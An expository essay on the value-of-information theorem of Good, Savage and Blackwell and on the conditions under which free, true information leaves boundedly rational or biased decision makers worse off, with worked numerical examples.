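# When True Information Leaves a Boundedly Rational Decision Maker Worse Off

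## What does it mean to say that more information never hurts?

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount a decision maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. Between 1951 and 1967, the statisticians David Blackwell, Leonard Savage and I. J. Good each proved a version of the claim that this amount is never negative for an ideally rational agent, so long as the information costs nothing. The same idea is behind much ordinary advice, such as to get a second opinion, read the label or publish the data.

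People are boundedly rational rather than ideally rational, which means that they have limited attention, memory, time and powers of reasoning. A set of true facts can lead them to a worse decision than they would have made without it. Sometimes the person who chose the facts intended this. The problem also matters to people who supervise AI systems and learn much of what they know about a system's work from its own reports. Where the guarantee fails for boundedly rational people depends on what Blackwell, Savage and Good proved and what they assumed in their proofs.

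### A decision with and without a signal

A decision problem consists of acts, possible states of the world, and a number, called the utility, for each pairing of an act with a state. The agent does not know which state is actual but assigns each a probability. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the states' probabilities. An agent who maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest expected utility.

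Most of what follows uses a small example with payoffs from *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer 2023). An investor is considering a project that may be good or bad, and assigns each state a probability of 1/2. Act A, staying out, pays 0 in either state. Act B, going in, pays 20 if the project is good and −30 if it is bad. B has an expected payoff of −5, so the investor stays out. B's expected payoff is zero when the probability of a good project is 3/5, so B is the better act only above that probability.

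Now suppose the investor can run a test first. In the good state the result is always "high". In the bad state it is "high" one time in three and "low" otherwise. The result is a signal, which means information whose chance of appearing depends on the true state. Statisticians call the rule that sets those chances an experiment.

The investor's probabilities before the test are the prior, and those after it are the posterior. To get the posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior by the chance of the observed signal in that state, then divides by the sum of these products. The total probability of "high" is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The good state contributes 1/2 to that total, so the posterior for a good project after "high" is (1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4. "Low" never occurs in the good state, so the posterior for a good project after "low" is 0.

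At a probability of 3/4, B has an expected payoff of 20 × 3/4 − 30 × 1/4 = 7.5, and the investor goes in. At 0 the investor stays out. Seen from before the test, that makes 7.5 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, an expected payoff of 5. Without the test it was 0, so the test is worth 5. In general, for acts a, signals s and utility u:

Value of information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

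### Why the value cannot be negative

The proof in Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) relies on changing what counts as an option. Savage calls the original choice the basic decision problem. An agent who will receive a signal before choosing faces a derived problem, where the options are plans that assign one of the original acts to every possible signal. The investor has four plans. The middle columns show each signal's contribution to a plan's expected payoff, calculated by multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities.

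| Plan | From "high" | From "low" | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B whatever the result | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| B after "high", A after "low" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A after "high", B after "low" | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The two "whatever the result" plans are simply the acts the investor had to begin with. The test took nothing off the menu and put two more plans on it, and the best item on a longer menu cannot be worse than the best item on part of it. That is the whole proof, and it works for any finite number of acts, states and signals. In Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation". (Whether a real person has that freedom is another matter.)

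In Savage's own illustration, a shopper decides whether to buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes, which may be poor, fair or excellent. The shopper can first taste a few or ask the woman alongside how they look to her, and this observation has five possible outcomes. A plan assigns a purchase to each outcome, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. Without the observation, the best choice is to buy 1 pound, which is worth 1 unit of utility. With it, the best plan is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the outcome gets more favourable. That plan is worth about 1.26, so the observation adds about 0.26. Knowing the quality outright would bring the total to 2.

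*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out Good's algebraic argument line by line. Each act and signal together get a sum over states, in which each term is the state's prior probability times the chance of the signal in that state times the act's utility there. With acts as rows and signals as columns, the investor's sums are 0 and 0 for act A, and 5 and −10 for act B. An agent who decides after the signal can take the largest entry in each column, 5 and then 0, for a total of 5, while one who decides beforehand has to take a whole row, for a total of 0 or −5. Taking the largest entry in each column never gives a lower total than taking a row. The best totals are equal only when one act is best after every signal, and then the signal has no bearing on the choice and is worth nothing.

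The value of the test can also be shown on a graph of the investor's highest expected payoff against the probability p that the project is good. The curve is flat at 0 until p = 3/5 and then rises along the line 50p − 30. Any curve made of the highest parts of several straight lines is convex, meaning that it never bends downward. Börgers (2023) proves this in a few lines in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*. The test splits the prior of 1/2 into posteriors of 0 and 3/4, whose average, weighted by how likely each is, equals the prior. A straight line joining the points on the curve at these two posteriors has a height of 5 at p = 1/2, where the curve is at 0. This gap is the value of the test.

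### An expected gain can still be a loss

With probability 1/6, the project is bad but the test still comes up "high". The investor then chooses B and loses 30, but would have lost nothing without the test. The investor has made no mistake, because the result was genuine, the updating was correct, and B was the right choice on the evidence. The loss is also consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average over all possible outcomes. Good projects add 1/2 × 20 = 10 to that average and misleading results subtract 1/6 × 30 = 5, leaving a gain of 5.

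Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that true evidence can lead a person to a worse outcome, so the theorem is not obvious on the ground that true evidence always helps. He imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so the person plans to stay in. The person then learns that it is not raining, which is true. Going out now averages 10, so the person goes out, but it is windy, and the person gets 6 instead of the 8 from staying in. Before learning whether it was raining, the person could still expect to do better by finding out.

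The expectation in the theorem also uses the agent's own prior, which the proof doesn't require to match the world. Suppose the investor believes that half of all projects are good when in fact one in ten is. The test now comes up "high" for all the good projects and a third of the bad ones, and the investor goes into every project that tests "high". Before each test the investor expects to gain 5, but the actual average is 1/10 × 20 − 3/10 × 30 = −7 per project considered, against 0 for an investor who never ran the test. This loss occurs even though the information was free and true and the investor handled it without error. The philosopher Skyrms allows for this in *The Value of Knowledge* by saying that coherence requires a person to believe in the value of knowledge.

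Janina Hosiasson, the Polish logician who first published the argument, had noticed the gap. In the journal *Mind* in 1931, she asked why people prefer probabilities that take more data into account. As Torsell reconstructs the paper, she gave two arguments about a long series of bets. One assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the outcomes, and concludes that the better-informed bettor will actually end up with at least as much. The other drops that assumption and reaches a weaker conclusion, which concerns only the gains the bettor expects.

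Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the result in the 1920s, including the upward-bending curve, in a manuscript that Skyrms found in the archive in 1986. Savage proved the result independently. Good's 1967 note answered a puzzle from A. J. Ayer. A racehorse has one probability of winning given its jockey's name and another given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should bet on the probability based on more evidence if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good replied that an agent who maximises expected utility cannot expect to do worse by using the fuller evidence, and may expect to do better.

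### Blackwell's theorem

Good compared having a signal with having none. Blackwell asked the harder question of when one experiment is at least as good as another for everyone, whatever their prior beliefs and stakes.

The answer uses an operation that statisticians call garbling, which passes the result of an experiment through a random process that has no access to the true state. For example, a careless clerk might copy out the investor's results and turn half of the "lows" into "highs". "High" would then appear in two thirds of bad cases, and the posterior after "high" would drop from 3/4 to 3/5. At that posterior the investor gains nothing by investing, so the value of the test falls from 5 to 0. In the Blackwell order, one experiment is at least as informative as a second if the second is a garbling of the first.

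Blackwell's theorem is that experiment F is a garbling of experiment E if and only if every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with E as with F, for any prior and any payoffs. Savage's reasoning covers the step from garbling to preference, because a person who has the clean result can add the noise and so imitate anyone who has only the noisy one. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the converse for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and removes the restriction. Good's result is a special case, since having no signal is equivalent to having one that is always the same.

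QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, describes the ranking through the posteriors: a more informative experiment spreads them further from the prior without changing their average. But the order is only partial, and many pairs of experiments can't be ranked. The investor's test is lenient, since it passes every good project and some bad ones. A strict test would fail every bad project and pass two thirds of the good ones. With payoffs of 20 and −30, the strict test is worth 6⅔ and the lenient test 5. With payoffs of 30 and −20, the lenient test is worth more. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so which one counts as "more information" depends on the decision.

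This sense of "more" is much narrower than the everyday one. If a hundred-page dossier omits a relevant figure that appears in a one-page note, the dossier need not rank above the note. When it doesn't, Blackwell's theorem gives the reader no reason to prefer the dossier.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs are short because the assumptions carry so much. There are six that matter here.

- The agent updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses afresh. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, stress that the guarantee needs the best act at every posterior; when a fixed rule such as a significance test picks the act, more informative data can do harm. Skyrms adds that the agent must also be certain in advance of updating and choosing correctly.
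- The agent holds a single, precise probability for each state. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, argues that the principle can fail for agents whose probabilities are ranges.
- The agent ranks acts by expected utility, with the states independent of the act chosen. Some rival theories of rational choice sometimes recommend turning free information down.
- Getting the information and thinking about it cost nothing. Good himself restricted the claim to cases where the cost of "collecting and using" evidence is negligible. Savage allowed for a subtler cost, that of a sick person who can live cheerfully enough with the fear of dying soon but would spend the remaining time in agony if certain of it.
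- Nothing and nobody reacts to the agent's learning. Skyrms recalls the film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. In games the trouble comes from other players, who may change their moves once they know what the agent knows.
- The agent knows the process that produced the signal. The investor's posterior of 3/4 depends entirely on the belief that a bad project comes up "high" one time in three. Suppose that the seller of the project runs the test, repeats it until it comes up "high", and passes on that run alone. The reported result is true. But every project now arrives with a "high", good or bad, and an investor who takes it for a single run will go into all of them and average −5, where an investor who had heard nothing would have stayed out and kept 0.

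## When can free information hurt even a fully rational agent?

Economists and philosophers have found cases in which a fully rational agent does better to refuse free information. None of these cases refutes Savage or Good, because each drops an assumption that their proofs need. Defenders of the theorem usually reply either that the information was not really free, because getting it changed something besides the agent's beliefs, or that the agent loses only because it cannot commit to ignoring what it learns. These replies work better in some cases than in others.

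### Other people react

The proofs assume that the outcome depends only on the decision maker's choice and the state of nature, not on what other players do. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which this assumption matters. The game has two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses T or B and, at the same time, player 2 chooses L, M or R. Each cell of the payoff table gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's, and ε is a positive number no greater than 1/2.

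| State | Player 1's move | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| 1 | B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | T | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| 2 | B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that neither player knows the state. M and R each give player 2 a high payoff in one state and nothing in the other. Against B they average 3/2, while L gives 2. Against T they average 3ε/2, while L gives 2ε. Player 2 therefore plays L whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can work this out, so player 1 plays B and each player gets 2.

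Now suppose that player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows that player 2 has learned it. In state 1, R gives player 2 more than L whatever player 1 does, and in state 2 the same is true of M. Player 1 doesn't know whether player 2 will play R or M, but knows that player 2 won't play L. Player 1 therefore plays T, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1, because B would give 0. Player 2 then gets 3ε, which is at most 1.5, and player 1's payoff drops from 2 to 1.

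Player 2 is worse off because player 1 knows that player 2 will learn the state. If player 2 learned it in secret, player 1 would still play B and player 2 would get 3. A binding promise to play L in both states would also keep player 2's payoff at 2, but an unenforceable promise would not help, because player 2 would gain by breaking it. The defenders are therefore right about this case, since player 1's move is part of what player 2 is uncertain about, and the learning changed it. Osborne concluded that only a lone decision maker can count on being free to ignore information.

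Used-car dealers are in a similar position, because a customer who knows that the dealer can tell good cars from bad may refuse to buy. Wheeler points out that one way to revive the trade would be to make dealers as ignorant as their customers. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) deals with a seller who gives some information away and charges for the rest. The free part can't benefit both buyer and seller, and the buyer's expected direct loss from it is at least as large as the seller's expected gain in revenue. In one example, the buyer cannot avoid the loss by ignoring the free part, because the seller can show it directly to a judge.

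News can also do harm by arriving before people have insured against it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical people who can trade claims to next year's corn. Each will have 200 units with probability 0.6 and 80 units otherwise. If one person secretly learns which it will be, they can sell the claims that will turn out worthless and buy the ones that will pay out, which raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and they all eat what they would have eaten anyway, so expected utility stays at 9.54.

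Public news is useless in that community, but it becomes harmful when people face different risks. Suppose a hill farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, a valley farmer does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with. If they agree in advance to share equally, each is sure of 50 sacks, with a utility of about 7.1. If a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who expects the good harvest has no reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is then 1/2 × 10 = 5.

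Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. The hidden-cost reply works here too, because the forecast made a contract unavailable and Savage's proof assumes that every original option remains. Farmers who had signed the contract before the forecast would lose nothing by hearing it.

### The probabilities are ranges

When an agent has too little evidence to settle on a single probability, we can represent its beliefs as a set of probabilities and update each one by Bayes' rule. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that Good's theorem does not hold for such agents.

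Their example has two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles in each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly 1/2, because any black marble missing from one urn must be in the other. Then the agent learns which urn the coin picked. The probability of black could now be anything from 0 to 1, whichever way the coin landed. Dilation is when a precise probability spreads into a range like this whatever the agent learns.

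Suppose the agent can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Before the agent learns which urn was used, the bet has an expected payoff of 1. The agent follows the gamma-maximin rule, which chooses the act with the highest minimum expected payoff across the whole set of probabilities. Once the agent knows the urn, the bet's minimum expected payoff is −1, so the agent declines it and gets 0. The agent can foresee this and would pay any amount below 1 not to be told. In Wheeler's version, which uses a coin and the football World Cup, the agent accepts a certain loss of 50 cents in place of a bet that had looked exactly fair.

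Bradley and Steele explain the result by treating the set of probabilities as a committee with one probability per member. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. If Mrs Black were in charge, she would want to learn the urn and bet only if it was X, for an expected payoff of 1.5. Mr White would also want to learn the urn, but he would bet only if it was Y, and he too would expect 1.5. But the committee makes the later choice together, and under gamma-maximin one pessimistic member is enough to block the bet. Both members therefore prefer not to learn the urn and to keep the expected payoff of 1.

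The evidence about the urns is free in the sense that it leaves the bet and its payoffs unchanged. Bradley and Steele accept that some apparently free evidence does change the payoffs. For example, someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* will enjoy it less after learning who did it. A defender of the theorem could insist that evidence is not free whenever an agent would pay to avoid it, but that would make the theorem true by definition.

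The reply about commitment is stronger. An agent who could decide in advance to take the bet whichever urn came up would keep the expected payoff of 1. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, measures the value of information this way, by comparing whole policies before the agent sees the signal. Ignoring the signal is one of the policies, so the value cannot be negative. Even without commitment, perfect information is safe under gamma-maximin, because an agent who knows the true state no longer faces a range of probabilities. An agent who learned the colour of the marble would bet only on black and could expect 1.5. The harm comes from partial information, after which the agent has to choose again with vaguer probabilities than before. Even partial information is not always harmful. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) gives a class of sets of probabilities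 for which a more informative experiment is still more valuable to an agent who follows a worst-case rule after seeing the data.

Bradley and Steele's own solution is a more permissive rule, which excludes an act only if another act has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set. Under this rule, an agent who knows the urn may either bet or decline. By Mrs Black's probabilities, learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on the agent's later choices. Paying a small fee δ to stay ignorant is worth 1 − δ. Neither option is better in every case, so the agent may do either.

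They prove that learning is always permissible under this rule. For each probability in the set, the agent might, after learning, do whatever that probability favours. By Good's theorem, this is at least as good on that probability as not learning, so staying ignorant can never beat learning outright. An agent therefore never has to pay to avoid free evidence. This is much weaker than Good's principle, because the rule still permits the agent to pay.

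### The agent does not maximise expected utility

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which most people violate expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* adapts them into a case against Good's theorem. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, with prizes in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
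| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but prefer gamble 4, a certain million, to gamble 3. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. The two choices differ only in what happens above 11, where both gambles in each choice pay the same. Independence is the principle that such shared outcomes should not affect a choice.

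Suppose the person learns, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the choice makes no difference. If it isn't, both problems become the same choice between a safe million and a chance of 5 million, so the person has to choose the same way in both. Someone who takes the safe million ends up with gamble 2 in the first problem, despite having preferred gamble 1 beforehand. Someone who takes the chance of 5 million ends up with gamble 3 in the second, despite having preferred gamble 4. Either way, in one of the two problems the person would rather not learn whether the number is above 11.

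Bradley and Steele, citing Wakker (1988) among others, give a general argument that an agent whose preference between two lotteries reverses when each is mixed with the same third lottery will sometimes pay to avoid free evidence. This is also why they think no rule for imprecise probabilities can improve on the permissive one. Gamma-maximin ranks every pair of options but violates independence by allowing such reversals, so it sometimes requires the agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

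The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which preferences like these can be rational. Under her rule, the value of an option is its worst payoff plus the sum of each possible improvement multiplied by a weight, which depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If each weight equals that probability, the result is ordinary expected utility, but a cautious agent uses lower weights.

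The investor can run the lenient test before deciding on a project, and the weight is now the probability raised to the power 1.6. After a "high" result, investing is worth −30 + 50 × (3/4)^1.6, or about 1.6, so the investor goes ahead. Before the test, the plan to invest only after "high" has a 5/6 chance of ending at 0 or better and a 1/2 chance of ending at 20. Its value is −30 + 30 × (5/6)^1.6 + 20 × (1/2)^1.6, or about −1. Staying out without the test is worth 0, so this investor would turn the free test down.

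The reason is the chance of a misleading "high". Ahmed and Salow make the general point that a little learning carries risks. An expected-utility maximiser always finds that the likely benefits make up for the risks, but a more cautious agent may not.

Commitment would help here too, since an investor who could promise to stay out after any result would lose nothing by running the test. Defenders of independence argue that agents like this are irrational because others can exploit them. For example, a bookmaker could charge them a dollar to withhold information. Ahmed and Salow collect several answers. One is that no such bookmakers exist, or that people would avoid them if they did. Another is that a person who knows they will choose differently after looking never really had the option of looking and then sticking to the original choice. A third is that perhaps rationality applies to a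 person at each moment rather than over time, in which case two rational choices can add up to a bad result, as the choices of two rational people can. Ahmed and Salow also warn against defending independence by saying that refusing free evidence is irrational, since that is the point in dispute, and this seems right. The agent loses because they can't commit, but whether they are at fault depends on whether rationality requires independence.

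Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of relying on unknown probabilities, can have the same effect. In an example from *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025), one urn holds six green balls, three blue ones and one whose colour is unknown. Another holds two green, five blue and three unknown. The agent has to guess which urn is in use and may first see a ball from it. A blind guess is worth 1/2. For a moderately ambiguity-averse agent, seeing the ball raises the value to about 3/5. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko then add ten balls about which the agent knows neither the colour nor the urn. Seeing a ball of either colour now makes a cautious agent's odds between the urns vaguer, and an agent who dislikes this enough will refuse to look. They also report an experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023) in which most of the ambiguity-averse subjects put a negative value on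 information.

### The choice is evidence about the state

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, the agent's choice is evidence about the actual state of the world. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. An experimenter has already predicted the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if they predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

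Evidential decision theorists rank an act by the payoff they would expect if they learned that they had chosen it. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking only the opaque box and $101,000 for taking both, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box first, and supposes that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An agent who looks knows what the box contains, and taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more whatever is there. The agent will therefore take both, which makes looking evidence that the box is empty. On these figures, an evidential decision theorist would give up nearly $800,000 to avoid looking, even though looking is free.

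Causal decision theorists ask instead what each act would bring about, given what is already in the boxes. They take both boxes whether or not they look, and looking takes no money out of the box, so they see no hidden cost. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general. Evidential decision theorists can reply that people who decline to look do tend to leave richer. An evidential agent who could commit to taking only the opaque box would have no reason to fear looking. The exception therefore arises under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, its main rival, and Good's theorem can't be used to choose between the two.

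Skyrms mentions another limit that applies to both. If free information never runs out and the decision can always wait, an agent who always accepts the next piece will never act. The theorem doesn't cover this policy because it assumes that the agent eventually stops looking and chooses.

### The observation is inexact

The second counterexample from Ahmed and Salow needs neither unusual preferences nor a predictor. An unmarked clock has one hand, which is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A person who looks can narrow the hand's position to three neighbouring directions. If the hand is at 53, for example, the person learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two bets are on sale at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before the person looks, each bet is worth 50 cents to them, so they buy neither.

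Suppose the hand is at 53 and the person looks. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so the probability of "even" is 2/3. The person buys the bet on "even" and loses 60 cents. If the hand is at 52, two of the three remaining positions are odd, so the person buys the bet on "odd" and again loses 60 cents. The same happens at every position on the clock. The person therefore knows beforehand that looking will lead to a losing bet, even though everything learned by looking is true.

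The example depends on the person not knowing exactly what their evidence is. Only a hand at 53 leaves exactly 52, 53 and 54 open, so a person who knew that these were the three open positions could work out that the hand is at 53. Good's proof rules out this kind of uncertainty by treating an observation as the answer to a question whose possible answers don't overlap. In the example they do overlap, because a hand at 53 is also compatible with what the person would learn if it were at 52 or 54.

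Ahmed and Salow consider the objection that a rational agent can always tell what its evidence is. They reply only that this is far from obvious, which is enough for their aim of showing that the theorem is not a platitude. Another objection is that the true position would look more likely than its neighbours. If the person gave it a probability of 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, looking would lead to winning bets. But whenever each neighbour gets more than 0.25, looking leads to losing bets at some price. Such probabilities would fit a person who, when made to guess the position, is right one time in three and never off by more than one.

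There is no hidden cost here, and committing not to bet would save the 60 cents. But this case is a weaker exception than the urns. The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian who knows which signal has arrived, so a person who cannot tell already falls short of that ideal.

Ahmed and Salow end with a principle they call Conditionality, which holds in both of their counterexamples. Under this principle, a rational agent will make an act depend on the true answer to a question whenever doing so is free. For example, if the person could program a machine to read the clock and buy whichever bet was going to win, they would gain 40 cents every time without seeing the clock. The machine gives them Savage's longer menu of plans and carries out the one they choose. Learning the answer is as good as having that menu only if the agent, once informed, will do what the best plan requires.

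## What happens to the guarantee when beliefs are not updated by Bayes' rule?

People who update wrongly will not always follow the best plan, even when they know exactly which signal has arrived. They may think a test is stronger or weaker evidence than it is, or misread its result. Free, true information can then harm them even if every other assumption in Savage's proof holds. Whether it does depends on the kind of error, and on whether the signal is compared with no signal or with a less informative one. A person may do better with a signal than without one in every possible decision, yet sometimes do worse with a more informative signal than with a less informative one.

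### How to score a mistaken agent

An ideal Bayesian chooses an act using the same probabilities that we would use to judge it. When an agent updates wrongly, we usually assume that the agent acts on the mistaken belief, and we judge the result by the correct one. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, defines the value of information for a biased agent in this way and illustrates it with a parking garage.

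A driver in Germany sees two gates, with the sign "Einfahrt" (entrance) over one and "Ausfahrt" (exit) over the other. The right-hand gate is the entrance in 80% of German garages. The driver scores 1 for choosing the entrance and 0 for choosing the exit. A driver who knows the 80% figure scores 0.8 on average without the signs and 1 with them, so the signs are worth 0.2. A British driver who believes the figure is 20% would choose the left-hand gate and score 0.2 on average without the signs. If this driver reads German, the signs are worth 0.8. If the driver thinks "Ausfahrt" means entrance, they choose the wrong gate every time, and the signs are worth −0.2.

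Braghieri shows that the value always splits into three parts:

Value to a biased agent = value to an ideal Bayesian + loss from errors made without the signal − loss from errors made after it

For the British driver who reads German, this is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.8. Information can therefore be worth more to a biased person than to an ideal one, because it can replace a bad prior. For the driver who has the signs backwards, the same calculation gives 0.2 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.2, and better signs would not help. With two states and two signals, a perfectly reliable signal gives someone who reads signals backwards the lowest expected payoff that any signal could, whatever the decision.

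### Some information against none

Whitmeyer shows the danger of overreaction using the investor's payoffs of 20 and −30. This time the test is weak, passing every good project and seven of every nine bad ones, so the correct posterior is 9/16 after "high" and 0 after "low". Both are below the investor's threshold of 3/5, so a Bayesian does not invest and gets 0.

After "high", the overreacting investor raises the probability that the project is good to 5/8, as if only three bad projects in five passed the test. At 5/8, going in appears to be worth 20 × 5/8 − 30 × 3/8 = 1.25, so the investor goes in. At the correct posterior of 9/16, it is worth 20 × 9/16 − 30 × 7/16 = −15/8. "High" comes up with probability 8/9, so the expected loss is 8/9 × 15/8 = 5/3, compared with zero without the test.

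The investor's belief is wrong by only 1/16, but that is enough to push it past 3/5. A small error does not limit the loss, because the loss grows in proportion to the stakes. For any agent who overreacts, there are decisions in which receiving a signal leaves the agent worse off than receiving none, by any amount, however large.

An agent who underreacts moves from the prior towards the correct posterior but stops short. Such an agent never does worse on average with a signal than without one. This follows from Morris and Shin's *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty* (1997) and from work by Braghieri. Suppose the agent switches from the act that was best under the prior to another act. The new act's expected advantage over the old one changes at a constant rate along the line from the prior, through the agent's new belief, to the correct posterior. That advantage is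 at most zero at the prior and at least zero at the agent's new belief, so it is also at least zero at the correct posterior. An underreacting agent therefore misses some opportunities, but any act it switches to is at least as good as the original under the correct posterior.

Morris and Shin's agent is a Bayesian with the right prior who is wrong about how likely each signal is in each state. They found the exact condition under which a signal cannot hurt this agent in any decision, and Braghieri restates it in terms that are easier to interpret. With two states and two signals, the agent must know which signal favours which state, and neither posterior may be more extreme than the correct one. An agent who treats the signal as pure noise is also safe. The investor's posterior of 5/8 fails this test because the correct posteriors range only from 0 to 9/16.

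With more states and signals, the guarantee can still hold when the agent confuses signals to some extent. For it to hold, the belief after each signal must be a mixture of the correct posterior and the beliefs the agent would hold after other signals. The prior must also be an average of the agent's posteriors, and a more likely signal allows less error.

*Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Benjamin in which underreaction is the most common bias, though overreaction also occurs. Braghieri points to recent experiments, by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler among others, in which people on average infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. If that pattern is general, weak evidence is the kind most likely to leave people worse off than no evidence. Underreacting to strong evidence would mainly make them miss opportunities.

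### More information against less

Underreaction is safe only when information is compared with no information. Whitmeyer takes an agent who always moves halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. With the investor's lenient test, which has correct posteriors of 0 and 3/4, this agent's belief after "high" is 5/8. That is still above 3/5, so the agent invests as a Bayesian would, and the test is worth the full 5.

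Now suppose that a finer test divides "high" into "fair" and "excellent". The three results are equally likely.

| Result | Correct posterior | Agent's belief | Act | True expected payoff of going in | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1/4 | Stay out | −30 | 0 |
| Fair | 5/8 | 9/16 | Stay out | 1.25 | 0 |
| Excellent | 7/8 | 11/16 | Go in | 13.75 | 4.58 |

The finer test is strictly more informative in the Blackwell order, since anyone could recover the lenient test by merging "fair" with "excellent". A Bayesian enters after either result and gets 5, so the extra detail doesn't change the Bayesian's payoff. The halfway agent stays out after "fair" and gets about 4.58.

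This agent would not notice the loss. By the agent's own beliefs, the lenient test is worth 2/3 × 1.25, or about 0.83, and the finer one is worth 1/3 × 4.375, or about 1.46. The agent would therefore choose the finer test and get less from it. Whitmeyer proves that any signal looks at least as good to the agent as none. More information always looks at least as good as less if and only if the agent's belief is a fixed linear function of the correct posterior, as it is when the agent moves halfway. People's sense that more information is helping them is therefore poor evidence that it is.

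Whitmeyer's main theorem returns to scoring by the correct belief. It covers rules that distort the correct posterior in a fixed way, so that the agent's belief depends on what the correct posterior is and not on which experiment produced it. Among these rules, only Bayes' rule meets two requirements together:

- A more informative experiment never gives a lower expected payoff, whatever the decision.
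- If one experiment is strictly more informative than another, there is some decision in which it gives a strictly higher expected payoff.

Economists and psychologists have proposed many models of biased updating, and the theorem makes it unnecessary to check each one. Whitmeyer lists Edwards's conservative updating, Rabin and Schrag's confirmation bias and Grether's model of distorted weights among those for which the guarantee fails.

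The halfway agent loses because the threshold, 3/5, lies between 9/16, its belief after "fair", and 5/8, its belief after an undivided "high". Any underreacting rule that gives different beliefs for neighbouring posteriors can lose in the same way, because we can choose payoffs that put the threshold between those beliefs. A rule can avoid this only by giving neighbouring posteriors the same belief. But then evidence that would tell those posteriors apart can't help the agent in any decision, so the rule fails the second requirement.

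If we drop the second requirement, a few other rules also qualify. One is the trivial rule, under which the agent holds the same belief whatever the evidence. This agent always makes the same choice, so more information does it no harm.

With only two states, there is a less drastic exception. Suppose an agent updates correctly when the probability of one state is between 0.1 and 0.9, but treats anything lower as 0.1 and anything higher as 0.9. Whitmeyer calls this extreme-belief aversion. The agent behaves like a Bayesian who can't choose certain acts, such as a bet worth taking only above 0.95. Savage's argument still applies to the remaining acts, so more information never hurts. But evidence that should move the agent from 0.92 to 0.98 never helps, because the agent treats both as 0.9.

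The exception disappears with three or more states, where Bayes' rule and the trivial rule are the only continuous rules that remain. If a rule that satisfies the first requirement replaces some posterior with a different belief, y, it must also replace all nearby posteriors with y. The region of posteriors replaced with y can end only at y. With two states, the possible beliefs form a line, so the region can stop at y and cover only one side of it. With three states, the beliefs form a triangle, which a single point cannot divide, so the region fills the whole triangle and the rule is trivial.

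The restriction to fixed distortions also matters. Whitmeyer constructs a non-Bayesian rule that meets both requirements by loosening the caps on extreme beliefs as the experiment becomes more informative. An agent who follows this rule can draw different conclusions from equally strong evidence, depending on what other results the experiment might have produced.

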